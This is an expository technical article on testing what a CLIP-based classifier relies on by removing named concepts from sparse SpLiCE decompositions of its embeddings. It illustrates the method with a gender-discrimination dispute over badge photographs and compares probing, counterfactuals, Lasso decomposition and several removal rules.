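# Removing concepts from sparse decompositions of embeddings as a test of what a classifier relies on

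## What it means for a classifier to rely on a concept

Concept ablation tests what a classifier bases its output on. The tester rewrites the classifier's internal description of an image or text as a short sum of named concepts, such as "glasses" or "forest", deletes one of them, and checks whether the prediction changes. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that works on an existing model without further training. A change in the prediction counts as evidence that the classifier relies on the deleted concept, and no change counts as evidence that it does not. How good that evidence is depends first on what "relies on" means, and people use the phrase for different claims.

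Suppose a company asks its staff to upload photographs for identity badges, and software sorts the photographs into suitable and unsuitable. The software rejects one woman's photograph. She knows of other women whose photographs were rejected, and she claims that the software reacts to gender.

### The parts of the classifier

The software in this example runs on CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP contains two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The image encoder turns the badge photograph into 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the version of CLIP, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusted both encoders so that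 an image and its caption got similar embeddings and mismatched pairs got dissimilar ones.

The last step of the classifier, called the head, turns an embedding into a score for each class. The company could have obtained its head in two ways. For a zero-shot classifier, it writes a description of each class, such as "a photo suitable for an identity badge" and "a photo unsuitable for an identity badge", and the text encoder embeds both. The classifier then assigns a photograph to the class whose description has the embedding more similar to the photograph's. This requires no labeled photographs. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. For a linear probe, the company instead collects past photographs that its staff accepted or rejected and fits the weights of a linear head to their embeddings, leaving the encoder unchanged.

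Researchers also fit linear probes that they don't intend to deploy, only to test whether an embedding contains certain information. One example is a probe for gender trained on embeddings of faces labelled "man" and "woman".

A concept is something a person can name and an image can show to a greater or lesser degree, such as glasses, a beard or a smile. Bhalla and colleagues restrict the term to what one or two words can express. In the badge case, "gender" has to mean gender presentation, the way the person looks in the picture, because the encoder receives only pixels.

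### Encoding, use and a changed decision

The woman's complaint could mean that the embedding encodes gender, so that a probe can recover it. It could mean that the head uses that information to compute the score. Or it could mean that the decision would have been different if she had presented as a man.

Encoding is easy to show for CLIP. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, embedded phrases such as "a face photograph of a man" and "a face photograph of a woman" and subtracted one embedding from the other. The difference is a direction in the embedding space, running from female to male. With **I** for the image embedding and **T** for the text embeddings, their gender score is

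**I** · (**T**<sub>male</sub> − **T**<sub>female</sub>),

and a positive value means "man". On 11,299 frontal face photographs this rule was right 95.5% of the time with the best of three CLIP versions. A linear classifier trained on the image embeddings reached 95.8%, so training added almost nothing. The badge software therefore almost certainly has gender in its embeddings. So does every other face classifier built on the same encoder, including one that only sorts photographs by sharpness.

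A toy classifier with two numbers in its embedding shows how encoding can hold while use fails:

> embedding = (gender, sharpness), where gender is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman
>
> score = 0 × gender + 1 × sharpness, and the photograph passes if the score is above 0

Two equally blurred photographs, one of a woman at (−1, −0.4) and one of a man at (+1, −0.4), both score −0.4 and fail. A probe on the first number predicts gender correctly every time, but the head multiplies that number by zero, so gender doesn't affect the score.

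If the weight on gender rises from 0 to 0.1, the woman's score becomes −0.5 and the man's −0.3. The head now uses gender, but both photographs still fail. A man passes where a woman would not only when sharpness lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Gender can also affect the result when its weight is 0 and the head ignores the gender coordinate. If we add a third number for long hair and give it a negative weight, the woman might well have passed if she had presented as a man with short hair. Long hair is then a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated.

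In a real embedding, gender is a direction rather than a single coordinate, but the same arithmetic applies. A linear head uses the gender direction if moving the embedding along that direction changes the difference between the class scores.

The woman's evidence that other women had the same trouble shows a gap in outcomes, but it doesn't establish that the classifier relied on gender. Radford and colleagues reported such a gap when they had zero-shot CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs with "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" among the available classes. CLIP assigned 16.5% of the male images to one of these classes, against 9.8% of the female ones. It may have used gender, beards, expressions or anything else that differs between the two sets of pictures.

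The same experiment shows why reliance is a property of the encoder and the head together. Radford and colleagues added a "child" class without changing the encoder, so every embedding stayed the same. Among images of children aged three to nine, the share that were assigned to a crime-related or non-human class fell from 35.0% to 4.3%.

### Trained networks in which encoding and use come apart

The toy example with a zero weight shows only that the mismatch is possible. The best-known demonstration in trained networks is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which split BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, into an encoder and a final classifier. It then erased one grammatical property at a time from the encoder's output and measured how well the classifier still predicted words. A linear probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began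 a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information moved word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. The probe did somewhat better on coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), at 92%, but erasing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five points.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe recovers a property and how much the model needs it. With six properties, this is weak evidence that no correlation exists. The result for phrase boundaries is a stronger argument, but it also depends on the setting. Erasing the boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points when it had to predict a hidden word, as in its training.

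Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements inside the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break a model's activity into features, to find which features the probe weighted most and which ones the model's answer was most sensitive to. The two lists shared about 12% of their entries. Deleting features on both lists flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. On statements they had not used to choose the features, the gap was narrower, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore also affected the model's answers, but less than the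 shared features did.

The mismatch also runs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) describes a vision network trained to count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count with over 90% accuracy from the vectors for image patches that contained objects, but replacing those vectors with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their vectors did change the answer.

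That last result is consistent with *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), which treats extractability as necessary, though not sufficient, for a model to use a property, because the requirement concerns what any probe could extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. A poor score from one linear probe therefore does not rule out that the badge software uses the property.

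There is some direct evidence that CLIP uses gender when it classifies portraits. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dehouche had CLIP classify 10,000 synthetic portraits. After he removed gender bias from the embeddings with a method borrowed from word embeddings, the links between "female" and "attractive" and between "male" and "rich" weakened. A probe could not have provided this evidence because it does not change the embedding.

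### Reliance as a counterfactual

A classifier relies on a concept if changing the concept while holding everything else fixed would change the classifier's output. "Output" can mean the score or the decision, for one photograph or on average over many, and the toy classifier with a weight of 0.1 shows that the choice matters. "Everything else" needs a more careful definition.

A test of the software that rejected the photograph has to keep that software's head fixed. Suppose the company erases gender from all its embeddings, trains a new head, and finds that the new head sorts photographs just as accurately. The company kept the training process fixed but replaced the head, so it has learned only that the task can be done without gender information. The old head may still have used it. Elazar and colleagues avoided an erasure technique that requires retraining because they wanted to study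 the original model's behaviour.

Experiments cannot settle the harder question of whether the other concepts should stay fixed. If "woman" changes to "man" while long hair, make-up and clothing stay the same, the comparison isolates the head's direct use of gender. If those features change too, as they often would in a photograph of someone who presents differently, the comparison also measures the head's use of them as proxies for gender. Both counterfactuals are legitimate, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. Which one is relevant to a dispute depends partly on what the law counts as discrimination.

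A concept ablation keeps the head and the weights of the other concepts fixed, so it directly tests whether the classifier uses the concept. It does not show how the score would change if the woman in the photograph were a man, partly because deleting "woman" produces an embedding without that concept rather than the embedding of a man. In the toy classifier with a weight of 0.1 on gender, deletion sets gender to 0 and moves the score from −0.5 to −0.4, half the distance to the man's −0.3.

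The ablation also starts from an embedding and skips the encoder, so it doesn't show how the encoder would have embedded a different photograph. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, distinguishes a useful intermediate test. The test changes the input so that the true value of a property changes, then checks whether the same probe gives the new value without retraining. A gender probe that actually relied on hair length would fail on a short-haired woman.

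To find out whether a classifier's use of gender presentation changes its decision, a tester needs matched photographs that differ in gender presentation but keep the same person, pose, background and lighting. The tester also needs to state whether hair and clothing may vary, and to run both photographs through the encoder and the original head. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recommends counterfactual data of this kind, such as a picture in which a dog is changed to a cat, but warns that this approach needs more specialised data than probing does.

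### The steps of an ablation and the classifier it tests

The procedure itself has four steps.

1. Decompose the embedding of the photograph into a short list of named concepts, each with a weight. This list is the sparse code.
2. Delete the concept in question by setting its weight to zero.
3. Rebuild an embedding from the concepts that remain.
4. Compare the head's output on this embedding with its output on one rebuilt from the full list.

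Bhalla and colleagues removed the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear" from sparse decompositions of the embeddings of celebrity photographs. The accuracy of a zero-shot classifier for glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while that of a zero-shot classifier for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. This is an easy case for the test, because the glasses classifier was built from a text description of glasses.

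The first step yields an explanation of the embedding. This explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the original classifier computes. Sharkey and colleagues use the word in a related sense for circuits, the parts of a network thought to carry out a task. They call a circuit faithful if it closely approximates the behaviour of the whole network. A list such as "woman, smile, office" may describe the badge photograph well and still be unfaithful. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), who applied SpLiCE to text embeddings in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, stress that the weights are fitted after the fact and are not activations measured inside CLIP. They add that different sets of words can rebuild an embedding about equally well. The appearance of "woman" on the list is therefore no evidence that the head uses that concept.

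Faithfulness has to be judged against a particular classifier, and there are three to consider. The original classifier applies its head to the original embedding. The second applies the same head to the reconstruction, which is the embedding rebuilt from the full sparse code. The third has a new head trained on the sparse codes. Their accuracies can be indistinguishable. On MIT States, a dataset of objects in various conditions, Bhalla and colleagues report the same score, 0.883, for a linear probe on CLIP embeddings, for that probe on reconstructions from about seven concepts, and for a new probe trained on SpLiCE's output.

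If these figures are accuracies, each classifier is wrong on 11.7% of images, and any two could disagree on up to 23.4% if their errors fell on different images. The accuracies also do not always match. On the celebrity photographs, the zero-shot head recognised gender in reconstructions with an accuracy of 0.97, while a new linear head trained on SpLiCE's output reached 0.89. The rejected badge photograph went through the original classifier, whereas an ablation compares two outputs of the same head on rebuilt embeddings. The ablation's result therefore applies to the woman's case only to the extent that the head treats the reconstruction of her photograph as it treated the original.

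## Decomposing an embedding into named concepts

A tester who wants to remove "woman" from the rejected badge photograph's embedding first needs a sparse code that can include "woman". SpLiCE finds the short, nonnegative combination of word embeddings that comes closest to the photograph's embedding. The result depends on which words the tester supplies, how the tester moves the image and word embeddings into the same region of space, and how heavily the method penalizes long lists of words.

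### The vocabulary

Bhalla and colleagues took their words from the captions of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images that developers use to train open versions of CLIP. They discarded samples marked as not safe for work, ranked the remaining one- and two-word phrases by frequency, and removed near-duplicates. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. No two concepts in the vocabulary have a similarity above 0.9, and they also dropped any two-word phrase whose similarity to the average of its two words was above 0.9. They kept the 10,000 most common single words, such as "coffee" and "silver", and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party".

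CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into an atom. Embeddings in the main experiments have 512 dimensions, and the dictionary has about 29 times as many atoms. With this many atoms, the dictionary can include both "day" and "night", but many different codes can describe the same embedding.

### Centring images and words

Word embeddings can't directly describe an image embedding, because CLIP places images in one cone and texts in another. Combining text embeddings with positive weights only produces vectors inside the text cone. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions, Bhalla and colleagues found an average similarity of around 0.3 between two images or two captions, but near zero between an image and a caption.

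Researchers call this the modality gap and disagree about its cause. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews studies that attribute the gap to the narrow cones in which untrained encoders already place their embeddings, and others that attribute it to local minima in CLIP's training objective. It also reviews experiments that provide evidence against initial conditions as the cause.

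SpLiCE deals with the gap by subtraction. Write **z**<sub>img</sub> for the photograph's embedding, **t**<sub>i</sub> for the embedding of the i-th word, **μ**<sub>img</sub> for the mean embedding of COCO's training images, **μ**<sub>con</sub> for the mean of the vocabulary embeddings, and σ for rescaling a vector to length 1. Then

> **z** = σ(**z**<sub>img</sub> − **μ**<sub>img</sub>)
>
> **c**<sub>i</sub> = σ(**t**<sub>i</sub> − **μ**<sub>con</sub>)

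and the vectors **c**<sub>i</sub> form the columns of the dictionary **C**.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the image and text embeddings as aligned after centring, when the average similarity was zero within and across the two kinds. A zero average doesn't show alignment, because the mean of all dot products between two sets of vectors equals the dot product of the sets' means. Subtracting the means therefore pushes the average towards zero wherever the individual vectors lie. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that centring shrinks the gap between image and text embeddings but doesn't close it. On six models, centring reduced the distance between the image and text means from 0.77–1.13 to 0.34–0.46. For the original CLIP, another of the paper's measures of the gap barely changed, from 0.684 to 0.686.

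A learned correction, unlike subtraction, requires training. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trains a linear map from text embeddings towards image embeddings, which narrowed the gap on three datasets and slightly widened it on a fourth.

Centring also affects classification. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), centring both image and text embeddings changed zero-shot accuracy by between −4.2 points on flowers and +4.1 points on satellite images, with class descriptions tailored to each dataset. This is a good reason to add the image mean back, as SpLiCE does, before applying a head built for uncentred embeddings.

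Because the method adds the mean back at the end, a weight of zero on a concept means that the concept is present in the average amount for the photographs used to compute the mean, not that it is absent. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed their COCO mean and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which describe photographs in general. A mean over the company's own badge photographs would be less neutral, because it would contain a face, a plain background and whatever gender presentation is most common among the staff.

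### Solving for the weights

Ideally the code would use the fewest concepts that reach a chosen similarity to **z**. Finding it would mean searching through combinations of 15,000 atoms, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem, the nonnegative Lasso:

> minimise ‖**Cw** − **z**‖² + 2λ‖**w**‖<sub>1</sub>, with every weight in **w** at least 0

Here **w** is the sparse code, a list of 15,000 weights, and **Cw** is the weighted sum of the atoms. The first term is the squared distance between that sum and the centred photograph. In the second term, ‖**w**‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the weights, and λ sets the penalty per unit of weight.

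With a single atom **c**, the expression becomes w² − 2w(**c** · **z**) + 1 + 2λw. Its minimum is at w = **c** · **z** − λ, or at zero if that number is negative. So λ is both a threshold that an atom's similarity has to exceed and an amount that comes off the weight of every atom that does. Four made-up atoms at right angles to each other show the effect:

| Concept | Similarity to photograph | Weight at λ = 0.2 | Weight at λ = 0.3 |
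|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| smile | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| office | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| lamp | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Raising λ removes "office" from the code and makes the weight of "woman" three times that of "smile", although their similarities differ by less than a third. The weights therefore depend on λ as well as on the photograph. In the main experiments, λ values of about 0.2 to 0.3 gave codes of 5 to 20 concepts. Values of λ from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), which applies SpLiCE to embeddings of geographic locations, writes the penalty as λ rather than 2λ.

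The deductions also leave **Cw** too short. In the example its length at λ = 0.2 is only 0.30. Bhalla and colleagues therefore rescale it to length 1, add the image mean and rescale again:

> reconstruction = σ(σ(**Cw**) + **μ**<sub>img</sub>)

The paper's text describes both rescalings, but its printed formula omits the inner one. This omission matters because an average similarity of 0.3 between images implies a mean vector of length about 0.55, which would outweigh an unscaled code of length 0.30. Anyone reporting an ablation should specify which version they ran.

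### When such a decomposition exists

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that together are sufficient for a sparse, nonnegative decomposition to exist:

1. Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
2. Its embedding depends on those concepts and on nothing else, such as lighting, camera orientation or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so their contributions scale with the amount of each concept and add up.
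4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

Under the linearity assumption, the photograph's embedding is a sum of contributions, one from each concept present, and the sum has few terms because few concepts are present. If images and texts are aligned, text embeddings can replace the image contributions. The proof in the appendix adds a fifth assumption, that a word's embedding is the contribution of the concept it names.

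Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly, and some of their results conflict with them. The modality gap violates the alignment condition. They also classify camera orientation and lighting as non-semantic, but their decompositions include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which they take as evidence that CLIP encodes perspective and lighting.

They consider linearity the most important condition and tested it with collages. Each collage had one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right. They embedded the collage and found the weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings that best matched the collage's embedding. On ImageNet and MIT States, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the similarity between the weighted sum and the collage's embedding was 0.76. CIFAR100 gave slightly lower values, while joined captions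 reached a similarity of 0.88.

The weights are close to the 0.5 that simple averaging would give, but a similarity of 0.76 leaves 42% of the collage embedding's squared length unexplained. Some similarity is also expected even between unrelated images, since any two images have a similarity of around 0.3. If the collage were no more related to its parts than that, the best weighted sum would still reach a similarity of about 0.4. The measured 0.76 is clearly above this baseline, so CLIP is roughly additive for two pictures on one canvas. Glasses may not add to a face in the same way, because they are part of the face rather than a second picture beside it.

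### Why the weights are nonnegative

A positive weight on "tiger" is easy to interpret, but it is hard to say what a negative one would depict. A negative weight on "day" could stand for "night" if antonyms had opposite embeddings, with a similarity of −1, but Bhalla and colleagues found that 71 pairs of antonyms had an average similarity of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. A word and the same word preceded by "not" were even more similar, at 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. Because CLIP doesn't place a concept and its negation on opposite sides of the space, SpLiCE gives antonyms their own atoms.

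When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstructions came slightly closer to the original embeddings, but the concepts matched human captions less well because many of the negative ones named things that weren't in the picture. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) found further support for non-negative weights in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*. They learned a group of atoms for each labelled concept and used the groups to retrieve images that share a given concept. On COCO, with one CLIP version, allowing negative weights lowered their retrieval score from 0.959 to 0.927 for broad categories and from 0.765 to 0.646 for finer ones.

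Neither result shows that a classifier ignores what is absent. Captions seldom mention missing things, so a comparison with captions favours nonnegative codes. Suppose the badge software lowers the score of anyone who wears glasses. A man passes because he isn't wearing glasses, but his code contains no "glasses" concept to delete, so ablating it doesn't change his score. The software's dependence on glasses shows up only in photographs of people wearing them, or if the vocabulary has a word for a face without glasses.

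Centring adds to this difficulty. If an embedding is a sum of concepts with nonnegative weights, subtracting the mean embedding subtracts each concept's average weight. A concept missing from the photograph then has a weight of minus its average. The existence proof doesn't cover these centred embeddings, which are the ones the Lasso decomposes. For rare concepts the average is close to zero, so this hardly matters. But people are common in everyday photographs, and a nonnegative code can represent their absence from an empty street only through words such as "deserted", if at all.

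### Why the code can change when the photograph barely does

Suppose the vocabulary contains "glasses" and "eyewear" with a similarity of 0.88, just below the cutoff for duplicates, and λ is 0.25. One photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to "glasses" and 0.46 to "eyewear". The Lasso gives "glasses" a weight of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. This accounts for 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22 of the similarity to "eyewear", and the remaining 0.24 is below λ, so "eyewear" gets a weight of zero. In a second photograph the two similarities are swapped, so "eyewear" gets 0.25 and "glasses" gets zero. The photographs are almost the same as far as glasses go, but deleting "glasses" removes the 0.25 weight from the first photograph's code and doesn't change the second's. Bhalla and colleagues sensibly deleted both words in their glasses experiment.

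Results on sparse codes show how much protection there is against such switches. When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, every vector has infinitely many exact codes, as *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) notes. But short codes can be unique. A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, and a theorem in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that a vector has at most one exact code with fewer nonzero weights than half the spark. Subtracting one such code from another would give a combination of fewer atoms than the spark that adds up to zero, which the definition of spark excludes.

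*On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) explains that in the best case, where every set of n atoms in n dimensions is independent, exact codes of up to n/2 atoms are unique. For a 512-dimensional embedding, that limit would be 256 atoms, and SpLiCE uses far fewer. But the theorem doesn't cover SpLiCE's codes, because they are approximate.

The best case is also optimistic for word embeddings. Computing the spark of a dictionary this large is impractical, so the usual substitute is coherence, the highest similarity (ignoring sign) between any two atoms. The spark is at least 1 + 1/coherence. This guarantees that a five-concept code is unique only if the coherence is below 1/9, or about 0.11. The average pair of antonyms already exceeds that after centring, and near-synonyms will be much more similar. Without the guarantee, the tester can't assume that a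 code is unique, though it may be.

Restricting the weights to nonnegative values can help make codes unique, but centring removes this benefit. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (2013) cites a necessary condition for a nonnegative solution to be unique, which amounts to all atoms lying on one side of some plane through the origin. Centred atoms can't satisfy this condition because the differences between the vocabulary embeddings and their mean add up to zero, so some positive combination of all the atoms equals zero. Adding that combination's weights to an exact code changes the code but not the reconstruction. Only the penalty on the total weight excludes such additions.

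We can test whether a code is stable by recomputing it with a slightly different λ, a different image mean or a vocabulary without some of the synonyms. If "woman" disappears from the badge photograph's code under such changes, we learn little from ablating "woman" alone. Rerunning the Lasso with the same photograph, vocabulary and λ doesn't test stability, because the problem normally has a single solution.

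### How the vocabulary limits the test

A concept without an atom can't receive a weight, so nobody can delete it. Overall performance is a poor guide to whether a vocabulary includes a particular concept. Bhalla and colleagues tested two 10,000-word vocabularies on CIFAR100, one from COCO captions and one from LAION, and the two performed almost identically. They could still differ on a word that matters for badge photographs, such as "headscarf".

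The two-word limit excludes some concepts. ImageNet has classes like "red-breasted merganser", and adding its class names to the vocabulary considerably improved accuracy on reconstructions. *SCoCCA* (2026), which uses SpLiCE as a baseline, adds the class names for every dataset. Adding them makes sense for describing images but can make a test of reliance less informative. If "merganser" is an atom, it can take weight that would otherwise go to "lake" or "red beak". The code then repeats the class without showing which cues support it.

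One word's meaning can also include another's. Most of the active concepts in SpLiCE codes are nouns, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that nouns replace adjectives and verbs by including their meanings, as "lemon" includes "yellow" and "fruit". Similarly, a code could convey gender through "bride" or "actress" with no weight on "woman". The tester therefore has to decide which words belong to the concept before running an ablation.

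Filtering a concept vocabulary can remove the concepts a tester is looking for. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) had a language model score candidate concepts and told it to give high scores only to those that were visible, useful for telling classes apart and free of shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This filter is reasonable for their goal of building a classifier with sensible concepts, but a tester using the same vocabulary couldn't find out whether a bird classifier relies on forests.

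*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument against fixed vocabularies. It proves that if no combination of the vocabulary's atoms can reproduce the true concepts, the reconstruction error has a lower bound that grows with the mismatch. The theorem allows combinations of thousands of atoms, with positive or negative weights. Combined this way, 15,000 word embeddings can almost certainly reproduce every direction in a 512-dimensional space, so the mismatch and the bound are both zero. SpLiCE's reconstruction errors are better explained by its short lists and nonnegative weights. A concept with no word of its own will usually be spread over several other words, which is a problem for ablation even when the reconstruction is good.

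### Other ways to decompose an embedding

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) expresses the decomposition of a whole dataset as **A** ≈ **ZD**, where the rows of **A** are embeddings, the rows of **D** are atoms and the rows of **Z** are codes. The paper shows that many methods solve this problem and differ only in their constraints. SpLiCE is one of these methods, with **D** fixed in advance.

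| Method | Atoms | Weights | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | fixed list of words | nonnegative, with a penalty on their sum | known in advance |
| Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit | fixed list of words | nonnegative, up to a chosen number | known in advance |
| Nonnegative matrix factorisation | learned, no negative entries | nonnegative | added afterwards |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned, often more than there are dimensions | nonnegative, few above zero | added afterwards |
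| Singular value decomposition with Varimax | learned, at right angles | either sign, mostly small | added afterwards |

Orthogonal matching pursuit replaces λ with a direct choice of how many concepts to use. The nonnegative version starts with the atom most similar to the target, fits its weight, and subtracts the weighted atom from the target. It then adds the atom most similar to the remainder, refits all the weights, and repeats until it has the chosen number of atoms. It doesn't shrink the weights, so "glasses" in the earlier example gets 0.50 instead of 0.25. The remainder then has a similarity of only 0.02 to "eyewear", so the choice between near-synonyms is as abrupt as before.

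*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) used this algorithm to name directions in CLIP's internal weights. It reconstructed the directions well but often combined unrelated words, even in lists of five. Taking the words most similar to each direction gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions. The paper's compromise adds a bonus for words that resemble those already on the list. For one direction it returned "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". A reader can see that the direction concerns red, but a tester who wants to remove red from such a code has to delete all five entries.

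Gong and colleagues reduce the overlap between concepts by adding one to their dictionary only if it is linearly independent of those already there. A given reconstruction then has exactly one set of weights, which solves part of the uniqueness problem. This limits the vocabulary, because a dictionary for 768-dimensional embeddings can have at most 768 linearly independent concepts.

Nonnegative matrix factorisation learns both the atoms and the codes, and allows no negative numbers in either. CLIP embeddings contain negative numbers, so *SCoCCA* first adds the same constant to every entry to make them all nonnegative. The atoms have to reproduce this constant as well as the image content, so deleting an atom also removes part of the constant, which is unrelated to any concept.

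Li and colleagues avoid the shift by allowing negative entries in the atoms while keeping the weights nonnegative. They also use labels to assign each group of atoms to a concept, such as "animal", from the start. In their comparison on COCO with one CLIP version, retrieval by concept scored 0.929 with the learned groups, 0.791 with the unfiltered embedding, and 0.683 with SpLiCE's words sorted into the same categories. Labelled training images gave the learned groups an advantage, but they don't explain why SpLiCE scored below the unfiltered embedding. The automatic sorting of words into categories may be partly responsible.

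Their work also shows that the size of a concept's share depends on how one measures it. Fitting the "animal" atoms to an embedding on their own generally gives a different component from fitting them together with the atoms of every other concept in the image, because the groups of atoms aren't at right angles to each other. The joint fit assigns shared content to one concept or another, while the separate fit leaves it in the "animal" component. Removing the separately fitted component may therefore remove some of the neighbouring concepts too.

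A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that produces the code in one pass and a set of atoms that turn the code back into an embedding. It can discover cues that nobody thought to name, but its atoms are unlabelled, and labelling each one precisely is a separate task, as *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* points out. Gong and colleagues automated it by having a multimodal model describe the images that activate an atom most and a language model summarise the descriptions. Interpreting an ablation then depends on the label being right. According to Rocchi and colleagues, small changes in training can also produce very different atoms with similar reconstruction error. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds nonnegativity and a wider embedding into CLIP's training. This produces a new encoder, so studying it can't establish what the badge software does with its existing embeddings.

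Zhao and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which a collection of embeddings varies most, and keep 50 of them in their experiments on removing concepts. A Varimax rotation then turns these directions, keeping them at right angles to one another, so that each image has large weights on a few and small weights on the rest. With comparable numbers of concepts, their reconstructions were much closer to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's, but the names are less tidy. For one rotated direction, the best-matching descriptions involved drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set.

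Atoms at right angles are useful for ablation because removing one doesn't change the measured weight of any other. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the rotation recovers the true concepts, up to their order and sign, if the concepts' weights vary independently across images and take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution. Independence is a poor assumption in a discrimination dispute, because a proxy such as long hair is correlated with gender. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the rotation will separate the two.

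## Removing a concept and measuring the change

Suppose the code of the rejected badge photograph gives "woman" a positive weight. A tester can delete the word in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same photograph and head. In the example below, the score drops by 0.18, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the method.

### The removal rules

Let **z** be the centred embedding, **Cw** the weighted sum of atoms that approximates it, and **r** = **z** − **Cw** the residual. The concept to remove has atom **c**<sub>j</sub> and weight w<sub>j</sub>, and m<sub>j</sub> is the concept's average weight over a reference set of photographs.

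| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the weight and rebuild | **Cw** − w<sub>j</sub>**c**<sub>j</sub> | How much does this word's part of the code add to the score? |
| Subtract from the original embedding | **z** − w<sub>j</sub>**c**<sub>j</sub> | How much does it add when the head also receives the residual? |
| Solve again without the atom | **Cw′**, where **w′** is the best code with w′<sub>j</sub> = 0 | How much of the score depends on this word once other words can replace it? |
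| Project the direction out | **z** − (**c**<sub>j</sub> · **z**)**c**<sub>j</sub> | How much does the head get from anything that points along this atom? |
| Replace the weight by its average | **Cw** − (w<sub>j</sub> − m<sub>j</sub>)**c**<sub>j</sub> | How much does it matter that this photograph has more or less of the concept than usual? |
| Edit a probe on the codes | same code, but the probe's weight on the concept becomes 0 | Does this new classifier use the concept? |
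| Retrain the head after removal | altered embeddings and a new head | Can a classifier do the task without the concept? |

Bhalla and colleagues used zeroing for zero-shot classifiers, but for probes they edited the probe's weights. Zhao and colleagues also used zeroing, but with learned, orthogonal atoms. The first four rules change a linear head's score by the same amount when the atoms are orthogonal and the decomposition has no penalty on its weights, but they give different changes when the atoms are word embeddings, because those overlap.

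### The score change for a linear head

A linear head multiplies the embedding by a list of weights **u** and adds up the results. For a zero-shot classifier with two classes, **u** is the embedding of one class description minus the embedding of the other. A word that is equally similar to both descriptions therefore doesn't affect the decision.

Applied to the sum of atoms, the score splits into one term per concept:

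> **u** · **Cw** = w<sub>1</sub>(**u** · **c**<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>(**u** · **c**<sub>2</sub>) + …

Zeroing a weight deletes one term, so the score changes by

> −w<sub>j</sub>(**u** · **c**<sub>j</sub>)

The first factor is the amount of the concept in the photograph's code, and the second is the head's response to the atom. If either is zero, removing the concept doesn't change the head's output. When a concept has several words, such as "glasses" and "eyewear", the tester adds up the products for each word.

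The second factor doesn't depend on the photograph, so a tester with access to the head can compute it for all 15,000 atoms before looking at any images and list the words that could matter most. The list shows only what the head would respond to. A word that never gets a weight in the company's photographs can't change their scores, even if it ranks high on the list.

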